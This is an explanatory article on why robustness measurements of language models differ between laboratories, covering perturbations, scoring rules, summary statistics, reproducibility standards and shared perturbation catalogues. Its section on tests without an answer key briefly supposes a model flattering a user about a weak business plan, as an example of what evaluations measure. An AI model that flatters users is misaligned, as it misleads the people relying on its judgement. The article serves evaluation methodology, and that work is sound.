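# Comparing Language Model Robustness Measurements Across Laboratories

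## What a robustness measurement is and why laboratories' results differ

A robustness measurement tests whether a language model behaves the same way when someone changes the wording or appearance of a request but not its meaning. A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. People write prompts with spelling mistakes, odd spacing and varied phrasing, while many published tests use a single clean version of each question. To measure robustness, a laboratory asks the same question in several ways and records how much the model's answers change.

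People use these figures to compare two models, two versions of one model, or a developer's own result with an outsider's. Small changes of wording can change the results of these comparisons. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that a single such change altered the ranking of six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in 63% of cases.

More outside measurement is coming, since executives of six AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary pledge in September 2026 to work with an external auditor or evaluator. But according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no standard governs what evaluators' reports include, and the "system cards" that companies publish with new models can give little detail about how the results were produced. Readers therefore often lack the information they need to compare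 two such results.

### One item, from question to number

An item is a question or task before anyone alters it. An example is "A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. How long is the journey, in minutes?" The correct answer is 145.

A perturbation is a defined change to a prompt, such as a typo, a new layout or a paraphrase. It is meaning-preserving if it leaves the task and its correct answer unchanged; Romanou and colleagues also require that it remove no information the answer depends on. A program that makes typos by swapping neighbouring characters can easily break this condition, for example by turning 17:05 into 17:50, which would change the correct answer to 190.

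Each perturbation turns the item into a variant. Here are three variants of the train question, each with an answer a model might give, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

| Version | Prompt | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. How long is the journey, in minutes? | 145 minutes. | 1 |
| Typo | A trian leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. How long is the journey, in minutes? | 145 minutes. | 1 |
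| New layout | DEPARTURE: 14:40. ARRIVAL: 17:05. LENGTH OF TRAIN JOURNEY IN MINUTES? | 2 hours 25 minutes, or 145 minutes. | 1 |
| Paraphrase | How many minutes does a train take if it sets off at 14:40 and gets in at 17:05? | 165 minutes. | 0 |

The model gets two of the three variants right, or 67%, compared with 100% for the original, so its score drops by 33 percentage points. One item is too few for a reliable measurement, so a laboratory does the same for hundreds of items and averages the results.

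The perturbation set is the named, versioned collection of perturbations used in one measurement. In this example, it is "typo, new layout, paraphrase, version 1". The harness is the software that builds the prompts, calls the model and scores its responses. Romanou and colleagues built their tests on lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used harness.

Three statistics recur in published results. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number, so the variants' scores of 1, 1 and 0 have a mean of 0.67. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, which is (0.11 + 0.11 + 0.44)/3 = 0.22 here. It would be zero if all three answers were right. The standard error is the typical amount by which the mean would vary if the laboratory repeated the measurement on fresh samples. For n independent right-or-wrong scores with mean p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). An accuracy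 of 80% therefore has a standard error of 2 percentage points over 400 items and 4 percentage points over 100 items.

### Scores and distances

The drop of 33 points is a change in score, so calculating it requires a rule for deciding which answers are right. Some laboratories instead measure how much the answers change, whether or not they are right, which requires a distance metric for texts.

The usual tool is an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings commonly have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose an encoder gives "145 minutes" the embedding (3, 4) and "165 minutes" the embedding (4, 3). Their cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers divided by the product of their lengths: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Texts with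 similar embeddings score near 1. A common measure of distance is 1 minus the similarity, here 0.04.

So the model went from right to wrong, but its answer hardly moved in embedding space. Conversely, if a variant prompts the model to write out four lines of working before it arrives at 145, the answer moves a long way but the score doesn't change. "Accuracy fell 4 points" and "the answers moved 0.2 in embedding space" describe different things, and no formula converts one into the other. The 0.2 also can't be interpreted unless the laboratory names the encoder.

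### Two laboratories, one model

Laboratories A and B are fictional. A belongs to a company and B to a university. They test the same version of the same model on the same 400 items, all short questions like the one about the train, and each publishes figures for robustness to "typos, layout and paraphrase". A reports that accuracy falls 4 points and that answers move 0.20. B reports 11 points and 0.35. Anyone who read only the headline figures would think B had tested a much more fragile model.

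| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | one misspelt word per prompt | three misspelt words per prompt |
| Text before the question | none | five solved examples |
| Scoring rule | right if the correct number appears anywhere | right if the first number is correct |
| Runs of each prompt | five | one |
| Encoder | encoder 1 | encoder 2 |
| Accuracy, original items | 84% | 82% |
| Accuracy, typos | 81% | 71% |
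| Accuracy, new layout | 80% | 76% |
| Accuracy, paraphrase | 79% | 81% |
| Published fall in accuracy | 4 points (mean over perturbations) | 11 points (worst perturbation) |
| Published distance | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Some of the gap comes from the perturbations. Both laboratories report using "typos", but B alters three times as many words. Tran (2026) points out in *perturber* that "typos" may not mean the same edit in two studies. Paraphrases can vary even more, since each laboratory may use a different language model to write them.

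The laboratories also differ in their prompt path, which is the full record of steps that turn an item into model input and the model's output into a score, including any earlier turns of a conversation. B puts solved examples before the question and A does not, which may help or hurt the model's performance. Their scoring rules differ as well. If the model answers "2 hours 25 minutes, or 145 minutes", A's rule finds 145 and marks the answer right, while B's rule stops at the 2 and marks it wrong. B's table then shows a failure under the new layout, even though the model's answer is the same. Differences like these also affect scores on the original items, where the laboratories already differ by 2 points.

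The laboratories also use different summary statistics. A averages its three falls from original accuracy (3, 4 and 5 points) and reports 4. B reports the largest of its three falls (11, 6 and 1), which is 11. B would have reported 6 if it had used the average, or 10 if it had used the range, which is the difference between the best and worst scores over the perturbation set. The published figures differ by 7 points, while the mean falls differ by 2 and the worst falls by 6.

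The same thing happens in real data. In Romanou and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over six benchmarks, the worst paraphrase did not lower the model's score (a drop of −0.01 points), but the gap between the best and worst paraphrases was 2.37 points. One laboratory could honestly report these results as no effect, and another as an effect of more than two points.

Two laboratories can get different results by chance if they run each prompt too few times. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Suppose that on 320 of the 400 items the model is either always right or always wrong, and that it gets each of the other 80 right half the time. B runs every prompt once, so its mean fall has a standard error of about 1.3 points from this randomness alone. A runs every prompt five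 times, which reduces its standard error to about 0.6. The 2-point difference between the two mean falls has a standard error of 1.4, so it could easily be due to chance.

The distances need a separate explanation. For the same two answers, "145 minutes" and "2 hours 25 minutes", encoder 1 might return a similarity of 0.80 and encoder 2 might return 0.65, because their makers trained them on different texts for different purposes. The distances are then 0.20 and 0.35. If every pair of answers gave these distances, the encoders would account for the whole gap between the laboratories' published distances, and the model could have given both laboratories identical answers.

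The published figures are not enough to split the 7 points between perturbations, prompt path, summary and chance. Three typos may do more harm after five solved examples than they do alone. If so, the share attributed to the typos depends on which difference B removes first.

### Tests without an answer key

Unlike the train question, alignment evaluations often have no correct answer. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as people intend, for example whether it stays honest under pressure or flatters its user. The laboratory commonly has a second language model, called the judge, score the replies.

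These tests have the same comparison problem, and it may be worse. Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable set-ups add noise to safety evaluations, sometimes so much that fair comparison becomes impossible. They find problems at every stage, from choosing test data to generating replies and judging them. They acknowledge that some of these shortcomings have practical reasons.

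Suppose that laboratories A and B both test for flattery by showing the model a weak business plan. A's prompt ends "What do you think of my plan?" B's ends "I've worked on this for a year. What do you think?" B's judge finds more flattery. The extra sentence may have caused the difference, or B's judge may be stricter, or B may have drawn an unlucky batch of replies. To rule out luck, B would have to run the plain prompt many times and check that adding the extra sentence changes the score more than repeating the plain prompt does. Even then, someone could object that the extra sentence changes the meaning of the request, since a considerate person might also answer more gently after hearing about the year of work. Laboratories can use the answer key to settle such disputes about the train question, but for flattery they have to agree beforehand on what counts as the same request.

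### Repeatability and reproducibility

Measurement science has separate terms for a laboratory's agreement with itself and its agreement with other laboratories. The international standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (ISO, 2023) defines repeatability as the closeness of agreement between independent results obtained within a short time using the same method, test items, facility, operator and equipment. Reproducibility is the closeness of agreement when the method and test items stay the same but the facilities, operators and equipment differ. ISO treats these as two extremes, with repeatability describing the least variability in a method's results and reproducibility describing the most. The standard covers methods that give a single value on a continuous scale, even if that value is calculated from many observations, and an average fall in accuracy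 is such a value.

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012), defines reproducibility more broadly than ISO does, allowing different measuring systems to follow different procedures. A and B used different methods, so their results show poor reproducibility under JCGM's definition but do not test it under ISO's. The broader definition suits current robustness testing because, as Tran observes, researchers tend to write their own perturbations for each study.

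JCGM also defines intermediate precision, which is agreement within one location under one procedure over a longer time, while other things, such as the operators or the measuring system, may change. If A repeats its test after six months with new staff and a new release of its harness, it measures intermediate precision, and it would learn more from a close match than from five runs in one afternoon.

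Suppose B repeats its whole test five times in a week and gets falls of 9.5, 12, 11.5, 12.5 and 9.5 points, with a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1.4. A does the same and gets falls between 3 and 5 points. Each laboratory has good reason to trust its own figure, yet the two sets of results do not overlap.

ISO's statistical model accounts for this by splitting every result into three parts:

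result = general mean + laboratory component of bias + random error

The random error changes from run to run, and averaging shrinks it: four times as many runs halve it. The laboratory component is whatever a laboratory does the same way every time. B's scoring rule stops at the first number on Monday and again on Friday, so its effect is in all five results and in their average, and no number of further runs will expose it. Because the two parts are independent, their variances add:

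reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

Suppose many laboratories tested this model, each with a repeatability standard deviation of 1.4 points, and their components of bias had a standard deviation of 5 points. The reproducibility standard deviation would be √(5² + 1.4²), or 5.2 points. If every laboratory ran its test a hundred times and averaged the results, the standard deviation of those averages would still be 5.0 points.

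ISO defines the laboratory component relative to the average over all laboratories, not to the true value, so it does not identify which laboratory is wrong. A laboratory that disagrees with every other may be the only one with a sound scoring rule. In chemistry, an outside body can often settle the matter by certifying a reference sample, but nobody can yet certify that a language model loses exactly 4 points to typos. Where there is no theoretical, certified or consensus value, ISO accepts the mean of a specified population of measurements as the reference, so someone must first specify which measurements belong together. JCGM similarly asks anyone who reports reproducibility to state, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

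## Deciding what the comparison should show

Laboratories A and B could have avoided much of their disagreement by deciding, before either ran a test, what their perturbations represent, which statistic to report, and whether every model should get the same prompts. A laboratory that makes these choices after seeing its results can easily drift towards the ones that suit it. The test questions also affect the comparison, because a model's answers vary more on hard questions than on very easy ones, and more on questions of opinion than on questions of fact.

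### What the perturbations stand for

When A reports that accuracy falls 4 points, it could be making the narrow claim that accuracy falls 4 points on average under its own three perturbations, or the broad claim that accuracy falls about 4 points when users reword these questions. The broad claim treats the three perturbations as a sample of all the wordings users might write. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction for test questions, between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on the wider population of questions the benchmark represents.

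The broad claim is more uncertain. B's three falls (11, 6 and 1 points) have a standard deviation of 5 points. If B had drawn its perturbations at random, the mean fall would have a standard error of 5/√3, or 2.9 points, because another draw could have produced gentler or harsher perturbations. That is more than twice the 1.3 points that come from the model's randomness. Running the same prompts again would barely reduce the standard error, so B would need to test more perturbations.

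B did not draw its perturbations at random, and could hardly have, since nobody has a list of every wording users might write. A laboratory can list a narrower population, though. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a grammar, a set of rules for generating prompt formats. Each field in a prompt has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The rules change separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options, but they keep the descriptor's wording, so the meaning should stay the same. The researchers drew formats at random from those the rules allow. Their results apply to layouts an ordinary user might choose, but not to typos or paraphrases.

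Two laboratories that make the narrow claim must use identical perturbations. If they make the broad claim, they can use different ones, as long as both sample them from the same population in the same way.

### Choosing a summary statistic

The accuracies that A and B published are enough to calculate four common statistics, but not a fifth.

| Statistic | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | average accuracy over the perturbations | 80% | 76% |
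| Mean drop | accuracy on the original items minus the mean score | 4 points | 6 points |
| Worst case | lowest accuracy under any perturbation | 79% | 71% |
| Range | highest accuracy minus lowest | 2 points | 10 points |
| Changed items | number of items whose answer changes | unknown | unknown |

The mean score estimates how well the model does for a typical user, but it mixes sensitivity to wording with general ability. A model that averages 76% may simply be weaker on every prompt than one that averages 80%.

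The mean drop removes the difference in ability, but it depends heavily on the original prompt. Suppose a developer tries ten wordings whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and keeps the best one as the original. The best of ten will be about 3 points above the average wording, so the model will show a drop of about 3 points even if none of the other wordings is unusually hard. A laboratory should also state whether it reports the drop in percentage points or as a percentage of the original score. A fall from 40% to 36% is 4 percentage points, or 10% of the original score.

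The worst-case score is useful for questions about risk, but it doesn't measure how often users would write the prompt variant that produced it. It also tends to be too low, because the lowest of several noisy scores is often low partly by chance. The laboratory can check for this by running that variant again and reporting the new score.

The range depends only on the highest and lowest scores. Suppose one model scores 80% on nine variants and 60% on the tenth, while another scores 80% on five variants and 60% on the other five. Both have a range of 20 points, but a user who picks a wording at random has a 10% chance of the low score with the first model and 50% with the second. Sclar and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, which they call spread, and also plot the full distribution of scores. Laboratories also need to agree on whether the original prompt belongs to the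 set. If A included it, A's range would rise from 2 points to 5.

The number of changed items can be large even when every other statistic is small. B's accuracy fell from 82% on the original items (328 of 400 right) to 81% on the paraphrases (324 right). As few as 4 items may have changed, but if the 72 items the model got wrong on the originals were entirely different from the 76 it got wrong on the paraphrases, then 148 changed. Tran's *perturber* includes a real case in which the mean hardly moved although many answers changed.

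If B repeats the same prompt, about 40 of the 80 items that the model gets right half the time will switch between right and wrong. B needs that count as a baseline.

Researchers also count changes in different ways. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as robust on an item only if its answers are equivalent in all 24 test configurations. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) calculates the share of variants that get the model's most common answer. A model that gives the same answer in 23 of 24 configurations scores 0 on that item under the first rule and 0.96 under the second. Both rules give a high score to a model that repeats the same wrong answer.

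Scores under the strict rule also depend on the number of variants. If a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each variant right, it gets all 5 variants right 77% of the time, but all 24 only 29% of the time.

### Why larger sets give larger ranges

Every extra variant is another chance to find a new best or worst score, so the range can only stay the same or grow. If scores over variants follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected range over n independent variants is:

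expected range = σ × ∫ [1 − Φ(x)ⁿ − (1 − Φ(x))ⁿ] dx

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal value falls below x. A point lies inside the range unless all n scores fall below it or all n fall above it, and the integral adds up the chance of lying inside over every point. With σ at 2 points, the results are:

| Variants | Integral | Expected range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.33 | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 3.08 | 6.2 points |
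| 20 | 3.73 | 7.5 points |

If A used 5 variants and B used 20, B would on average report a range 2.8 points larger for the same model.

Sclar and colleagues measured this effect on older models. They scored 500 formats on each of 31 tasks, then calculated how much the range would grow with the number of formats sampled. They expected it to grow by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks when the sample rose from 10 formats to 20. In their main experiment, which covered 53 tasks and several LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, they found a median range of 7.5 points over 10 formats. They describe such figures as lower bounds.

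Two laboratories with the same formats and the same budget could also report different ranges if they search for the best and worst formats differently. Sclar and colleagues' tool, FormatSpread, spends half of a fixed budget looking for the best format and half looking for the worst, giving more test items to the formats that look most promising. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, it found a range within 1 point of the true one, while dividing the evaluations evenly among the formats came within 4 points.

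Chance adds to the range too. In the example of B's model, the score from one run of a prompt has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points from chance alone. If B ran the same prompt ten times without perturbing it, it should expect a range of about 3.4 points.

The simplest remedy is for both laboratories to use the same number of variants and the same number of runs. If one has already used 20 variants and the other 5, the first can repeatedly draw 5 of its 20 at random and report the average range of those smaller sets. The scores need not be normally distributed, but both laboratories must have drawn their variants from the same population. If the scores are roughly normal, the laboratories can also divide each range by the integral in the table to estimate the standard deviation, which does not grow with the number of variants.

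### Same prompts or suited prompts

Giving every model the same prompt may be unfair, because the prompt may suit one model better than another. Sclar and colleagues compared pairs of prompt formats and found that the format that did worse on one model also did worse on a second model in only 56% to 61% of cases, depending on the models. Chance alone would give 50%. They also found that when either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one format, switching to a different format reversed the order by at least 2 points 14% of the time. These models are now old, but Romanou and colleagues found in 2026 that single perturbations often reorder models, which suggests that the problem remains.

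Government institutes have recently published advice on this choice. Bodies from nine countries and the European Union agreed on *Best Practice*, a guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is the network's first such document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It is intended for outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (24 July 2026), a summary by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

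The network separates how answers are scored from how a model produces them. Scoring should always use the same criteria and graders, because otherwise an apparent difference between two models may only reflect how they were graded. How strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose. Evaluators should hold a prompt constant if they want to know how it works on different models, but they may need to find a prompt that works well for a particular model if they want to know what that model is capable of.

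Sclar and colleagues' results support the strict rule on scoring. Their median range was 7.5 points when they checked whether the model gave the correct option a higher probability than the other valid options. The median rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, when they checked whether the written answer began with the expected text. Part of the increase may come from replies that named no valid option.

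A robustness test can give every model the same prompts or use prompts tuned to each model. A laboratory that wants to know how well a public chatbot handles many users' phrasing should give every model the same set of wordings, since users will not adapt theirs to the model. A company that writes its own fixed instructions for a model has reason to tune those instructions first and then perturb only the part that customers type. The two tests can rank models differently without either being wrong. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which reported on the network's earlier discussions, made a similar distinction between testing best-case performance and testing performance under expected real-world use.

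Tuning also leaves fewer test items for the final result. The network advises evaluators to tune prompts on one set of items and calculate the final result on another, and suggests reserving 20% to 30% of items for the final result as a starting point. For A and B, that would leave 80 to 120 of their 400 items and roughly double the standard error of each accuracy score. The network adds that the size of the tuning set matters more than its percentage, so a laboratory with a very large test can reserve a larger share for the final result.

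The network also links the choice of statistic to the purpose of the test, recommending mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. However, its guidance covers only existing automated evaluations, most of which test capability. It excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it does not apply to the flattery test that A and B ran. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so A and B could use it to agree on a common scoring rule, but not to decide what a remaining gap between their figures means.

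### Models with little room to vary

Accuracy near 0% or 100% limits how much a score can move. A model that gets 2% of the original items right cannot drop by more than 2 points, and one that averages 99% over ten variants cannot score below 90% on any of them. Comparing the robustness of a strong model with that of a weak one may therefore show only which is stronger.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that differences in robustness mostly reflect differences in performance. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 items from each of six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging whether film reviews are positive to answering graduate-level science questions. Their 24 configurations combined two paraphrases, two numbers of solved examples, three levels of added noise and two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is. They compared each model's performance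 on each dataset with its robustness under the strict rule. Performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On the film reviews, where every model scored between 95% and 97%, the models gave consistent answers across all 24 configurations on 81% to 94% of items.

Accurate models will agree with themselves to some extent simply because each of these questions has only one right answer. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often a model would agree with itself if its success in each configuration were independent of its success in the others. For the film reviews, this baseline was 33% to 54%, well below the observed figures.

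But that baseline is easy to beat. It treats every item as equally hard, while models tend to answer some items correctly more often than others. A model that always gets the same 90 items out of 100 right would be consistent on at least 90% of the items, but the baseline for 90% accuracy is 8%. So the comparison shows that errors cluster on particular items, which is not surprising. It does not show how much of the link between performance and robustness is built into the measure. The configurations also vary both wording and temperature, so some of the disagreement may not come from the wording.

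Even so, the finding affects comparisons between laboratories. If a new model beats its predecessor on both accuracy and robustness, the robustness gain may add little information beyond the accuracy gain. And if laboratory A tests on easy questions and laboratory B on hard ones, A will probably report a more robust model.

A laboratory can deal with this by comparing models with similar accuracy on the same items. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but their robustness was 78% and 56%. With 100 items, a 22-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, so models with similar accuracy can differ in robustness. Avoiding items that nearly every model gets right or wrong also helps, since the network warns that tests that are too easy or too hard are not useful for comparing models.

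Models with low accuracy need particular care if robustness is calculated from scores rather than answers. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also used results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, whose robustness measure falls as an item's scores vary more. On its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness of the 14 models listed, 0.63, but an accuracy of only 4%. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 47%, and a robustness of 0.59. Llama looks the most robust mainly because it is wrong almost every time, so its scores vary less.

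Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness, since it should improve as models master each task. That seems reasonable for tasks models have already mastered, but laboratories usually compare models on tasks that are still hard. The study also left out deliberate attacks and models whose parameters are not public.

### Questions of fact and questions of opinion

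Many alignment evaluations ask for a model's values or opinions, so researchers can't match models on accuracy. Answers to such questions also seem to change more than factual answers when the questions are reworded. Kamal and colleagues tested models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) on three sets of factual questions and three sets of opinion questions, including the Political Compass Test and items from the World Values Survey. In every prompt, they told the model to choose one labelled option, and they set the temperature to 0 to keep random word choice from affecting the results.

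Averaged over all seven kinds of perturbation, consistency under the majority rule was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions. The gap varied widely between perturbations.

| Perturbation | Factual | Opinion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
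| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

The overall gap of 0.062 therefore depends on the mix of perturbations. A laboratory that only swapped in near-synonyms would conclude that opinions are as stable as facts, while one that only reordered the options would find a large difference. If option reordering were excluded, the two averages would be 0.91 and 0.86. Kamal and colleagues conclude that researchers should report robustness for each combination of model, dataset and kind of perturbation, rather than as one overall score.

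A laboratory that copies this design has to decide what counts as the same opinion. When Kamal and colleagues shuffled the options, they tracked the correct answer where one existed, but an opinion question has none. The laboratory must therefore record which option the model chose, not just its letter or position. Otherwise, a model that gives the same opinion every time could appear to give different ones. The majority rule also treats a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as no smaller than a move from "agree" to "disagree". For a survey of values, a laboratory may prefer to measure how far the answer moves along the scale.

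## Building a shared set of perturbations

Once laboratories A and B agree on what to compare, they need perturbations that both can apply in the same way. Researchers have shared code for altering test inputs for years. CheckList (2020) offered targeted edits for testing language software, NL-Augmenter (2021) collected edits from many contributors, and PromptBench (2023) supplied prompts meant to make models answer incorrectly. But shared code doesn't guarantee identical edits, because people adapt it and change its settings. They may also describe the result with only a word such as "typos", which doesn't tell another laboratory how to reproduce it.

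### Why "add typos" is not a specification

HELM, a test suite from Stanford University, has two perturbations that most people would call typos. One replaces words with common misspellings from a list, and the other replaces random letters with letters from nearby keys. The table shows both applied to a sentence from Stanford CRFM's *Perturbations*, the suite's documentation. The misspelled version is the documentation's example, and the last row is one of many possible results of the keyboard rule.

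| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Already, the new product is not available. |
| Common misspellings | Aready, the new product is not availible. |
| Nearby keys | Alresdy, the new produvt is not available. |

The misspelling "availible" probably appears many times in a model's training data and "produvt" very rarely, so the two rules may do different amounts of harm.

Laboratories that name the same rule can still implement it differently. HELM's keyboard rule comes from NL-Augmenter, but Stanford CRFM changed it to use only directly adjacent keys, leave out special characters such as commas, and never replace a letter with itself. Because of the last change, the same probability setting produces more real typos in HELM than in NL-Augmenter.

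Default settings differ too. The Python library niacin gives each character a 1% chance of changing, while LangCheck sets the share of characters to change at 10%. The train question has 54 letters. At 1% per letter, 58% of questions of this length would come out unchanged, while at 10% they would have five or six wrong letters on average. Unlike the library it builds on, LangCheck also leaves digits alone by default, so the 17:05 in the train question stays the same. TextFlint skips punctuation and very common words.

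None of these keyboard rules reproduces all the errors people make. In a large collection of typing errors that Grudin (1983) describes, 43% of wrong letters came from the next key in the same row and 15% from the same column. Another 10% were mirror images, in which the typist used the correct finger of the wrong hand, for example typing "k" for "d". A rule that substitutes only neighbouring keys cannot produce these mirror-image errors.

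### What to write down

A specification should let a stranger produce the same text, character for character. A and B could replace "typos" with an entry like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | neighbouring-key typo |
| Rule | replace a letter with one next to it in the same row of a QWERTY keyboard |
| Parameters | two letters per prompt, in different words; no digits |
| Random seed | 0 |
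| Where it applies | the question only, not the instructions, solved examples or answer options |
| Order | after any layout change |
| Meaning check | two people read every variant |
| Version | 1.0, with the code that applies it |

A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so the same code with the same seed produces the same misspellings every time.

The "where" field matters for B, whose prompts contain five solved examples. If B's code also put typos in those examples, the prompt would contain six damaged questions instead of one. QSTN, a library for building prompts, has a function that perturbs a prompt's text but leaves placeholders, such as the slot for the answer options, unchanged. By contrast, HELM's lower-case perturbation changes both the input and the reference answers.

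Order matters when a laboratory combines perturbations. Tran gives the example of capitalising each word of "hello world" and then deleting the space, which produces "HelloWorld". Deleting the space first would produce "Helloworld".

Laboratories should also publish the number of prompts that each perturbation changed. A rule that expands contractions leaves the train question unchanged, because that question contains no contractions. Each unchanged prompt counts as zero in the average fall in accuracy, so a harmful perturbation can look mild because it rarely applies.

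The set needs a new version number whenever even one variant changes or a perturbation is removed. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025), a robustness framework from NVIDIA, shows why. It tests models with ten fixed prompts, which the researchers published in full, and its code is part of lm-evaluation-harness. One of the ten prompts sharply lowered every model's accuracy on two datasets, and the researchers left it out of their analysis to avoid exaggerated claims. Even without it, accuracy on one of these datasets, MMLU-Pro, varied by 1.3 to 15.2 points, depending on the model. A laboratory that runs all ten prompts will find larger ranges than the paper reports, even though both sets of results would be labelled SCORE. The safest course is to decide, before testing, when a prompt may be dropped.

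As a control, SCORE also runs one fixed prompt with five random seeds. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.1 405B gave the same answer all five times on only 73.4% of MMLU-Pro questions. Without such a control, laboratories using a shared set would attribute some of this randomness to the perturbations.

### A ready-made catalogue

*perturber*, which Tran built at IBM Research, provides definitions that laboratories can adopt instead of writing their own. It has 68 perturbations in 11 families, including typos, British spellings, layout changes, look-alike characters and extra quotation marks around the prompt. One family is a control that returns the text unchanged.

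Each function call applies exactly one perturbation. The user supplies the text, the perturbation's name, its parameters and a seed. To combine two perturbations, the user passes the output of the first call to the second, so the code records the order.

Most of the perturbations are deterministic, which means that the same inputs always give the same output. Tran ran all 63 deterministic perturbations 20 times with each of five seeds and found no differences. Another 16 perturbations ask a language model to rewrite the text, for example as a paraphrase, and Tran excludes these from the guarantee. (The two figures add up to more than 68, apparently because they include ten optional perturbations that run Brittlebench's own code and one that IBM withheld for licensing reasons.)

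Laboratories can run perturber as a Python library or as a network service. Tran compared the two in 378 cases, which would match 63 perturbations applied to six texts, and the outputs were identical every time. Laboratory A could therefore use the library and laboratory B the service without adding a difference between their prompts. Tran did not compare different releases of perturber, so both laboratories should still record which release they used.

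Tran also previews results from a larger study that uses the library on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 science questions. One perturbation swaps words that people often confuse, such as "their" and "there". It lowered accuracy by 0.85 points on average, or about 10 questions, yet around 50 answers changed on each model. If all 50 moved between right and wrong, about 30 became wrong and 20 became right. Random sampling of outputs can't explain these changes, because Tran always used the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. In one case, changing "of" to "off" in a question about which option is not a form of precipitation changed a model's answer from wind to snow.

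Tran does not provide a fixed benchmark list, arguing that one experiment's choices would not suit another. The catalogue marks eight perturbations as out of scope, including some that insert hidden instructions. Laboratories that choose different subsets of the remaining 60 can get very different results. In Tran's preview, realistic typos lowered scores by 2.30 points, repeated letters by 1.88 and extra spaces by 0.34. A laboratory that picked typos and repeated letters would report a mean fall of 2.1 points, while one that picked extra spaces and confusable words would report 0.6.

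### Checking that the meaning survives

Automatic edits can easily change the meaning of a prompt. HELM's documentation shows its synonym rule turning "This was a good movie, would watch again" into "This was a dependable movie, would determine again". A model that misjudged the edited review would not necessarily lack robustness.

Tran used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to judge whether perturbations preserved meaning in 313 pairs of original and perturbed texts. Formatting, padding and equivalent conventions, such as curly instead of straight quotation marks, preserved it in every pair, and word-level edits preserved it in 74%. The average for all in-scope perturbations was 67%, compared with 15% for the out-of-scope ones, which are meant to change the content.

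These figures depend heavily on the judge. Character edits, such as replacing letters with look-alikes, scored low, and Tran says this is by design, since a person can still read the text. But if a person reads the same meaning, the judge is wrong, and the low score measures a weakness of the judge. The judge also made the opposite error, passing a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which can hardly have the same answer. All the rates come from just six source texts, and Tran warns against using them to rank perturbations.

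Tran then compared the judge's verdicts with two automatic measures, the cosine similarity of the texts' embeddings and their length-adjusted edit distance. Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Spearman's correlation is 1 if two measures rank the pairs identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.57 with cosine similarity and −0.37 with edit distance.

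Tran concludes that cosine similarity mostly repeats the judge's verdict, while edit distance provides separate evidence that the text has changed. That evidence matters because a judge could score well simply by approving nearly identical texts. But Tran overstates the separation by describing edit distance as nearly unrelated to the judge's verdict. Their correlation is −0.37, meaning that heavier edits tended to get fewer same-meaning verdicts. The correlation of 0.57 between cosine similarity and the judge's verdict is too low for a laboratory to replace the judge with cosine similarity, which also has its own defects.

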